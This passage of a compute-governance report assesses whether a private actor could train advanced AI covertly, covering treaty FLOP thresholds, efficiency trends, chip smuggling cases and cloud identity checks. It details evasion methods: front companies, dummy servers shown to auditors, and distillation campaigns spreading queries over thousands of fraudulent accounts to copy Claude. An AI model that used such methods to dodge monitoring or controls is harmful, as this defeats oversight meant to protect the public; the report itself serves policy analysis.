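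At $35,000 a chip, DeepSeek's cluster would have cost about $70 million, which a billionaire could afford. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* says that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's and performed no better, but notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's total also covers only the model's training, not the earlier research. Its engineers were unusually good at using their chips efficiently, so a secret team with the same hardware should expect to do worse.

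The frontier has since moved well beyond that size. A rival with 10,000 H100s would need four years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, in a facility already large enough to attract attention. The largest known data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At the speed assumed here, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 19 days.

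A run started later with better methods would finish long before an eight-year run did. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a team facing any run longer than 18 months would finish sooner by waiting a year to start. In principle, a team could also spread its training over several sites, though this would make it somewhat slower and more complex.

### The limits in proposed agreements

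Proposed agreements set compute thresholds at very different levels. The draft treaty that Parshall uses as a test case, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and ban post-training above 10^23. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25, while Aguirre's proposal and that of Miotti and colleagues would both require a licence above 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27.

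A ban at 10^27 FLOP would hardly affect a covert programme, because even 10,000 chips would take too long to reach it. The licence requirement at 10^25 would matter more, since 1,000 chips reach 10^24 in a month and 10^25 in under ten months.

A rule on total FLOP is hard to apply to an undeclared cluster, because someone has to know what the chips have been doing. Partly for this reason, some proposals also limit how fast a cluster can run. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10^17 FLOP per second and Aguirre from 10^18, equal to about 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively at full speed. The draft treaty is much stricter, limiting unregistered clusters to 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s could cross the treaty's monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the banned level.

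Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. But R1, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24, already exceed their threshold for a ban, and anyone can download either model. An actor satisfied with these models' abilities would not need to break the ban.

### How quickly the requirement falls

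The computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the requirement halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of roughly three a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is about ten a year, with an 80 per cent range of two to fifty.

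MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It measures how quickly the training compute needed for an ability falls once somebody has achieved it, which is the relevant rate for an actor who wants to copy an existing ability. For each of several scores on a general index of AI performance, the study tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that score, and calculates how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold.

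These figures are shaky. The rates for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some of the trend lines are based on only two or three models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that reasoning models need less computing for training partly because they use more when they answer. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

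How fast the computing requirement falls makes a great difference to a small team. Suppose training a model with a given ability takes 10^25 FLOP today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, in two years it will be about 10^24 FLOP, which would still take eight H100s 11 years. After two years of tenfold annual falls, they would need one year, and after two years of 20-fold falls, three months. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling AI by restricting computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

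Part of the fall comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities using 3 per cent of the original training compute. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A covert programme could also avoid using that compute if it had access to a suitable model. However, distillation mostly helps a team catch up and would not by itself take it past the best existing models.

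Better data also helps small teams, and much of it is public. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) ran small-scale tests comparing the models and datasets of 2019 with later ones. On what they call a naive reading, their result means that better data accounted for most of the progress up to 2024. A secret team can download the public datasets without doing the research that produced them.

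Chips are improving more slowly than methods. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, so the price of a given amount of computing halves in about 1.7 years. Pilz and colleagues find that leading clusters do about a third more computing per watt each year. A cluster of a given capacity therefore becomes cheaper to buy each year and needs less electricity and cooling.

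These savings help with the small and middle aims much more than with the large one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computing power needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. Progress at the frontier came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5. Some developers need up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same result, so a secret team that knows only the published methods could be at a considerable disadvantage.

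### Starting from an open-weight model

An actor who downloads R1 avoids a training run that would take 1,000 H100s nearly four months, or eight H100s about 40 years. Adapting a finished model usually takes far less computing power. Eight H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is the draft treaty's limit for a single post-training run.

Downloadable, or open-weight, models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January. The lag in cyberattack skills was somewhat longer, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four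 months ago*.

The best open models need more than a home computer. A model's parameters have to fit in the chips' memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, eight H100s can hold at most 640 billion parameters, slightly too few for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Compressing DeepSeek-V3's parameters to half a byte each makes it fit, with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100. The smaller gpt-oss-20b takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card.

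Smaller models are further behind, but they are also improving. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b scores much better on a broad knowledge test than GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, although both took about the same computing power to train. In MIRI's data, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, matched in July 2025 the score that Llama 3.1 had reached a year earlier with 405 billion. A reader who examined that result could not explain it, and tuning to the tests may have contributed, so the two models may not be equally useful in practice.

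Running an open model is already cheap for some dangerous work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An actor could do the same with modest hardware and no new research, but would need more hardware to have many copies of a model do research of their own.

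An actor who starts from an open-weight model depends on what other developers choose to release. If they stopped releasing their best models, a small team could keep improving the ones it had, but it would probably fall further behind. Models already downloaded would still be available, though, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

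## Whether front companies could obtain the chips

A rich actor could afford the 1,000 chips of a middle-sized programme, but it is less clear whether it could buy them without revealing who was paying. The best evidence comes from the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, in which front companies have allegedly ordered from a few hundred chips to billions of dollars' worth. Much of this evidence consists of criminal charges that no court has yet tested.

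### What the export controls cover

The United States restricts AI chips mainly by their destination and by where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the rules and issues licences. Its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A dealer in Singapore who sends a server on to China therefore needs a licence, just as an exporter in California would.

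The controls cover only the most powerful data-centre chips. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, reported in April 2026 that China could still lawfully buy chips just below the limit, such as Nvidia's L20 and L2.

The rules have changed often since 2022, and some changes loosened them. The table draws on the committee's report, the BIS rule and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

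| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the limits and widens their scope |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement; a separate rule makes chip factories check their customers |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
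| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction; China then restricts imports of the chip itself |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider exports of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for five more countries, restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |

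The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose them because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, in which controlled goods go to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Buyers in these countries need no licence if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States and BIS receives certain reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the rule took effect on 19 November and restored earlier licence requirements for three wider groups of countries, one of which is countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

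The AI Diffusion Rule would have affected a private actor much more than any rule now in force. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes it as a sweeping system that governed who could import advanced chips, how many they could have, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. A rich buyer in a friendly country might have faced some of those limits, but BIS never enforced the rule. Under current rules, a company in the United States, Japan or most of Europe can generally buy the same chips without a licence, as long as it has no parent company in a restricted country.

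### What sellers have to find out

A know-your-customer check requires a seller to establish who the customer is and what the purchase is for. The November rule obliges chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other embargoed countries. The exemption for American companies also depends on knowing the ultimate parent. A front company exists mainly to disguise its real owner, and ownership registers are often too incomplete to reveal who that is.

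Large orders can attract scrutiny. Epoch AI quotes a press report about a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the American security think tank CNAS, a $120 million order of this kind covered servers with 2,400 H100s. A buyer in the middle range might therefore never place an order big enough to trigger a visit.

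Even a supplier with a lot to lose can fail to detect a front company. The chipmaker TSMC made nearly three million chips for an AI processor for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. According to the House committee, Sophgo ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. Researchers discovered this in October 2024 when they found one of the chips inside a Huawei processor. TSMC then faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

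Most chips also pass through several companies before anyone uses them. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the prosecutions show chips leaving the lawful market well after Nvidia had sold them.

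### The smaller prosecutions

The table lists five cases in the order they became public. The legal positions are those the House committee gave in April 2026. The chip counts come from Epoch AI, and the value of the Singapore servers from CNAS.

| Case | Goods | Cover | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Dell and Super Micro servers worth $390 million | A shell company as the supposed end user | Nine arrests; charges against three people |
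| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles, August 2025 | About 1,600 H100-equivalents, worth tens of millions of dollars, in at least 21 shipments | A front company, with shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | Charges against two people |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa, November 2025 | 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, equal to 126 H100s; $3.89 million in payments from China | A property company, with shipments through Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people |
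| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | False labels and export descriptions | One guilty plea; charges against two others |
| Thai front companies, March 2026 | An attempted order of 750 servers worth $170 million | Thai companies as the supposed buyers | Charges against three people |

The guilty plea in Operation Gatekeeper is the only legally established evidence in the table, and the rest is allegation. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, the company in that plea, and says they probably reached China.

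The committee describes the covers in more detail than the detective work, but several of the covers had obvious weak points. In the ALX case, the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China that were not the stated end users, a mismatch that a seller or a bank could have noticed. A property company has no clear reason to export AI chips. In Operation Gatekeeper, warehouse workers received instructions through a group chat, so people outside the inner circle handled the goods and had a written record of their orders. Singapore police raided 22 locations in their investigation, which shows how many places even a medium-sized scheme can involve.

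These schemes could also last a long time before anyone faced charges. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that prosecutors say the three defendants in the Thai case began conspiring in mid-2023. The indictment includes a purchase order dated 29 December 2023, more than two years before the charges.

Smaller purchases attract less attention. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers lacked the usual credentials, and the chips were part of much larger contracts. C4ADS worked partly from Chinese government records, and a private buyer that does not have to publish its contracts would not leave such records.

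### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. The defendants include Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior executive, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors set out the allegations in a March 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

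According to the charges, Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. A shipping company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while the defendants and Company-1's executives gave Super Micro false documents about the end user.

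The $2.5 billion is the total that Company-1 bought, and prosecutors have put a figure on only part of what reached China. They allege that at least $510 million worth went there in less than a month, between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI quotes the indictment as alleging that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it bought and that most of it went to China. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same average price, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the low end of the large aim.

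The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to hide the missing servers. Super Micro's staff came to audit Company-1's stock in August 2025, and some of the same replicas later stood in a warehouse that the Commerce Department was due to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. The department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the replicas fooled the inspectors.

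Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December 2026 with a superseding indictment, which replaced an earlier one. It adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, its customers and others, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) says he allegedly used his own companies to conceal that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China.

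Super Micro says that it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, but the orders allegedly continued. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarises messages in which Liaw allegedly asked Sun to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and named Megaspeed as the real buyer. Blocking one company achieves little if the same people can order through another, particularly when one of them is a senior executive of the seller.

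Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026. He is awaiting trial. Sun pleaded guilty in October, so his part is no longer only alleged. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", or Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. They do not accuse Nvidia of involvement either, and Huang told Congress in early December that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

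It is still unclear what first exposed the scheme. The March release mentions camera footage and encrypted messages but not where the investigation began. The US government says it has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. A later comparison of records also raised doubts about the company. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Epoch AI's model allows that it may have diverted none.

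### How many chips get through

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the same quantity. For the diversion estimate, it started with the chips reported missing in indictments and the press, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to account for false or exaggerated reports and raised it to account for undiscovered schemes. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who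 arrange imports themselves.

| Estimate | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. At 10 per cent, the true total would be ten times the amount detected, and at 80 per cent it would be only a quarter larger than that amount. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so the central guess draws on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The combined range is probably too narrow, because averaging the two estimates narrows it, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and both use some of the same press reports.

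Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, while Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling.

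For a private actor, the size of the individual cases matters more than the total. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Nine of the other ten entries involve fewer than 6,000 H100-equivalents each, including one about a college student with six chips. Investigators and journalists sometimes find small schemes, but nobody knows how many they miss. A covert programme with 1,000 H100s would amount to about 0.15 per cent of the median estimate, far too little to show up in trade statistics.

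Dealers are also easier to find than people who buy for themselves. Epoch AI cites reporters who found 70 to 100 sellers of restricted chips in 2024, mostly because the sellers were advertising for customers. The reporters learned much less about the buyers, though one seller described companies that ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

### How well the United States enforces the rules

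The House committee concludes that enforcement is too weak to deter smugglers. It says prosecutors find criminal violations extremely hard to prove, the agencies are short of resources, and legal caps keep civil fines low enough for companies to treat them as a business cost. It wants Congress to raise penalties and provide more staff for BIS and the Justice Department. It also wants chief executives to certify personally that high-risk licence applications are accurate.

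The committee is a political body campaigning for tougher laws, so its conclusion calls for some caution. Existing law already allows heavy penalties. Each defendant in the March indictment faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break export controls, and up to five years on each of two other counts. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million after unlawfully supplying a Chinese military university through front organisations.

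However, the slow pace of the cases supports the committee's view. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the first indictment to connect it with diversion came in December 2026. Epoch AI also notes a long gap between a BIS hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment. A programme that needed its chips for two years could finish its research before an indictment. Investigators can act before they bring charges, but only where they can reach the equipment.

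Enforcement does not depend entirely on the United States. Singapore made its own arrests, and the November rule puts pressure on other governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. A small country that knowingly sheltered a covert buyer could lose its own supply of chips, which makes it harder for a private actor to find a friendly government.

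The proposed laws would probably do more against smuggling to China than against other hidden buyers. The STOP Shells Act would extend export controls to companies that are majority-owned by a blacklisted company, but a private actor may not be on any blacklist. The Chip Security Act would require security features that detect diversion, such as location checks. Location checks would expose a chip that had gone to the wrong country, but not one used for secret work in the right country.

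### What would be different for a private actor

Dealers in these cases knew they could sell to a large market in China, so it was worth setting up companies, bribing or recruiting insiders, and paying brokers. Much of the alleged smuggling also ended in China, where US authorities could not enforce the export controls and where, Epoch AI notes, selling the restricted chips is not illegal. Prosecutors also allege that Shao's electronics company has links to the Chinese military, and US officials accuse a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

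That shelter matters most after the chips arrive. The House committee cites reports that DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand banned Nvidia chips. A US official said in February 2026 that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, but exposure did not end the work, as DeepSeek was reportedly still hiring engineers for the site two months later. A private actor has no such shelter, so it would have to keep its programme secret for as long as it ran, while someone smuggling chips to China mainly has to hide the shipment.

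Many private actors, however, would not need to smuggle chips. The export controls are meant to keep chips from China and other restricted countries, and do little to stop a wealthy European from buying them for a company in Europe. The buyer may still want to hide behind a front company, but a seller who checks for Chinese ownership would find none and have little reason to refuse. An actor under sanctions or based in a restricted country would need a scheme more like the ones in the prosecutions.

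Obtaining chips is hardly an obstacle for the small aim. A hundred H100s cost about $3.5 million at the price used earlier, and many ordinary companies buy that number. Even an actor in a restricted country could probably get them, since Chinese institutions obtained 56 in half a year through obscure suppliers.

An actor who can buy lawfully could also achieve the middle aim. An order for several hundred chips would make sense for a new AI company, which could do real AI research while hiding its owner or purpose. On the black market, the main extra cost is the dealers' markup. The servers in the $120 million order cost about $50,000 per H100, compared with the $35,000 that large buyers pay openly, so 1,000 would cost an extra $15 million, which a rich actor could afford. The greater risk is that every dealer, broker and freight company learns something about the buyer and may later talk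 to investigators. Sun's guilty plea shows that this is possible. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier deals, so a buyer who made only one purchase could still be exposed if the seller is caught in a later deal.

The Super Micro case is the closest comparison in scale to the large aim. If the allegations are true, a front company can obtain tens of thousands of chips, but this one had help from a co-founder of the manufacturer. An outsider would have to persuade suppliers to accept an order of $700 million or more from a company with little history. The outsider would also need a data centre ready to receive the servers, because one weakness in Company-1's story was the mismatch between its purchases and its storage space.

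A private actor who kept the servers in a real data centre at the declared address could show them to inspectors. Company-1 allegedly needed replicas because the real servers had gone to China. Counting the servers would confirm that nobody had diverted the chips, but it would not show who really owned the company or what the chips were computing. To find that out, inspectors would have to trace the money or examine the work, and current export checks mostly do not require them to examine the work of a buyer with no apparent link to a restricted country.

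## Whether computing power and models could be rented under a false identity

A programme that rents its computing power doesn't have to buy chips, move them across a border or find a building with enough electricity. But the work runs on somebody else's machines, whose owner keeps billing records and can cut the customer off.

An actor can rent chips or access to a finished model. A cloud provider rents out chips, and customers run whatever software they like on them, including open-weight models. An AI company sells access to a hosted model, which stays on servers the company controls and answers requests sent over the internet. The AI company learns much more about its customers than the cloud provider does, because their requests reveal part of what they are doing.

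### What a provider can see

| | Cloud provider renting out chips | AI company selling access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account details and login locations | The same |
| Payment | Who pays, how and how much | The same |
| Scale and duration | Number of chips and hours of use | Number and timing of requests |
| Traffic | How much data moves, and where it goes | The same |
| Content | Usually nothing, because the provider does not inspect it | Every request and answer, though some contracts limit what the company may store |
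| Purpose | A guess from the pattern of use | Often visible, but easy to disguise |

A cloud provider could in principle examine what its machines are computing, but customers with trade secrets would leave a provider that did so routinely. If hundreds of chips run at full load for weeks and constantly exchange data, the customer is probably training a model, but the provider can't tell from this what the model is for.

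A provider can miss a deception even when it has the full text of a conversation. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio whose 20-odd dating apps used the company's Claude models to pose as real people. In two weeks the fake profiles sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception. The studio also used other companies' models for other tasks, so each provider saw only part of the operation until Anthropic shared its findings.

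Customers can also reveal themselves through what they type. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses, and in one case the researchers accidentally disclosed secrets. A covert team using a hosted model would have to be careful about what it typed every day, which is hard to enforce if the staff don't know there is anything to hide.

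### What the law requires

The United States came close to a general identity check for cloud customers. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to collect know-your-customer information. Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. This reporting duty would have applied if the provider knew about the training or deliberately ignored a high probability of it. It would not have covered American customers, so a rich American working through an American company would have escaped it.

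BIS does not appear to have finalised the rule. *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Akin Gump, traces the rule to a 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity and a later order by President Biden on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training.

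Lawmakers have since focused on China. Export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad, so Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in Southeast Asia that they could not import. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models there. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote use as it does exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by May, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls.

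In November, BIS used its existing powers to do part of the same job. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies getting round the limits on physical chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chip sales to third-party data centres abroad will face much more scrutiny.

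Data centres therefore have a strong reason to ask whether a customer is Chinese, but much less reason to ask what the customer is computing. A European billionaire's company could pass the nationality check without lying, as it could when buying chips.

Europe and Asia do not seem to have filled this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission once a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, but it does not require cloud providers to report the run. Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent many of their chips, do not appear to have a general requirement to check customers who rent AI computing power either.

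### Fraudulent accounts

The best evidence on false identities comes from Chinese companies that wanted to copy Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Copying a model by distillation takes a huge number of exchanges with it, and the companies spread these over thousands of accounts opened with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) disclosed the first three distillation campaigns in February. Together they involved more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and described much larger campaigns.

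| Company | Disclosed | Period counted | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
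| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Many of these accounts would have looked ordinary on their own. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, an average of about six per account per day. Their coordination stood out more. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. In other cases, hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

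Anthropic then identified who was behind the accounts using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. False names hid very little once investigators had a likely culprit to compare the accounts with. An unknown organisation would be harder to identify, although Anthropic could still block its accounts.

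Blocking accounts did not end the campaigns. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. Alibaba made most of its known requests months after Anthropic publicly described its detection methods.

Later defences seem to have worked better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods left the copiers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the company's restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning caused the drop. Anthropic also requires proof of identity from customers whose activity suggests resale or a prohibited location.

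All these figures come from a company that sells the models and wants stronger laws against copying, and they cover only the campaigns it noticed. But other companies describe the same problem. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, OpenAI said most of the copying on its platform appeared to come from China, and Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

Most covert programmes would send far fewer requests. A team of 20 using a hosted model as an assistant might send a few thousand a day, about as many as a small software company, and would stand out only if the content revealed its purpose. Anthropic describes one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude for most of the engineering on a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The consultant's client was the state intelligence service, so this was not a rogue project,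 but it shows how much one person can build with one account.

### Resold access

A customer can also hide behind a reseller, which opens the accounts and passes requests on to the AI company. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a large grey market in China. One wholesaler supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of model use a day. Another reseller claims more than 20,000 customers and appears to use accounts linked to American universities. Leading listings for Claude access on the shopping site Taobao show 50,000 transactions, at a fraction of the official price.

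Criminals use such services too. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The agency blamed widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model.) The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI mainly gave them speed, scale and persistence. Resold or downloaded models were evidently good enough for these attacks.

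A reseller is a risky choice for a secret research programme because some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training material. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax wanted the conversations because the service offered only American models. The House committee says the resellers it identified send their traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with the Chinese state.

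Even a customer who thinks it is using a Chinese model may be using Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic's investigators later examined those requests. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. Another request contained working login details for a Russian government database. A covert team that used an intermediary would hide its name from the AI company, but it might reveal its work to several organisations it didn't know were involved.

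### Hosted or downloaded models

The best downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by some months, but a hosted model's owner can monitor its use, refuse requests and close accounts. An actor who downloads a model and runs it on their own chips avoids these controls.

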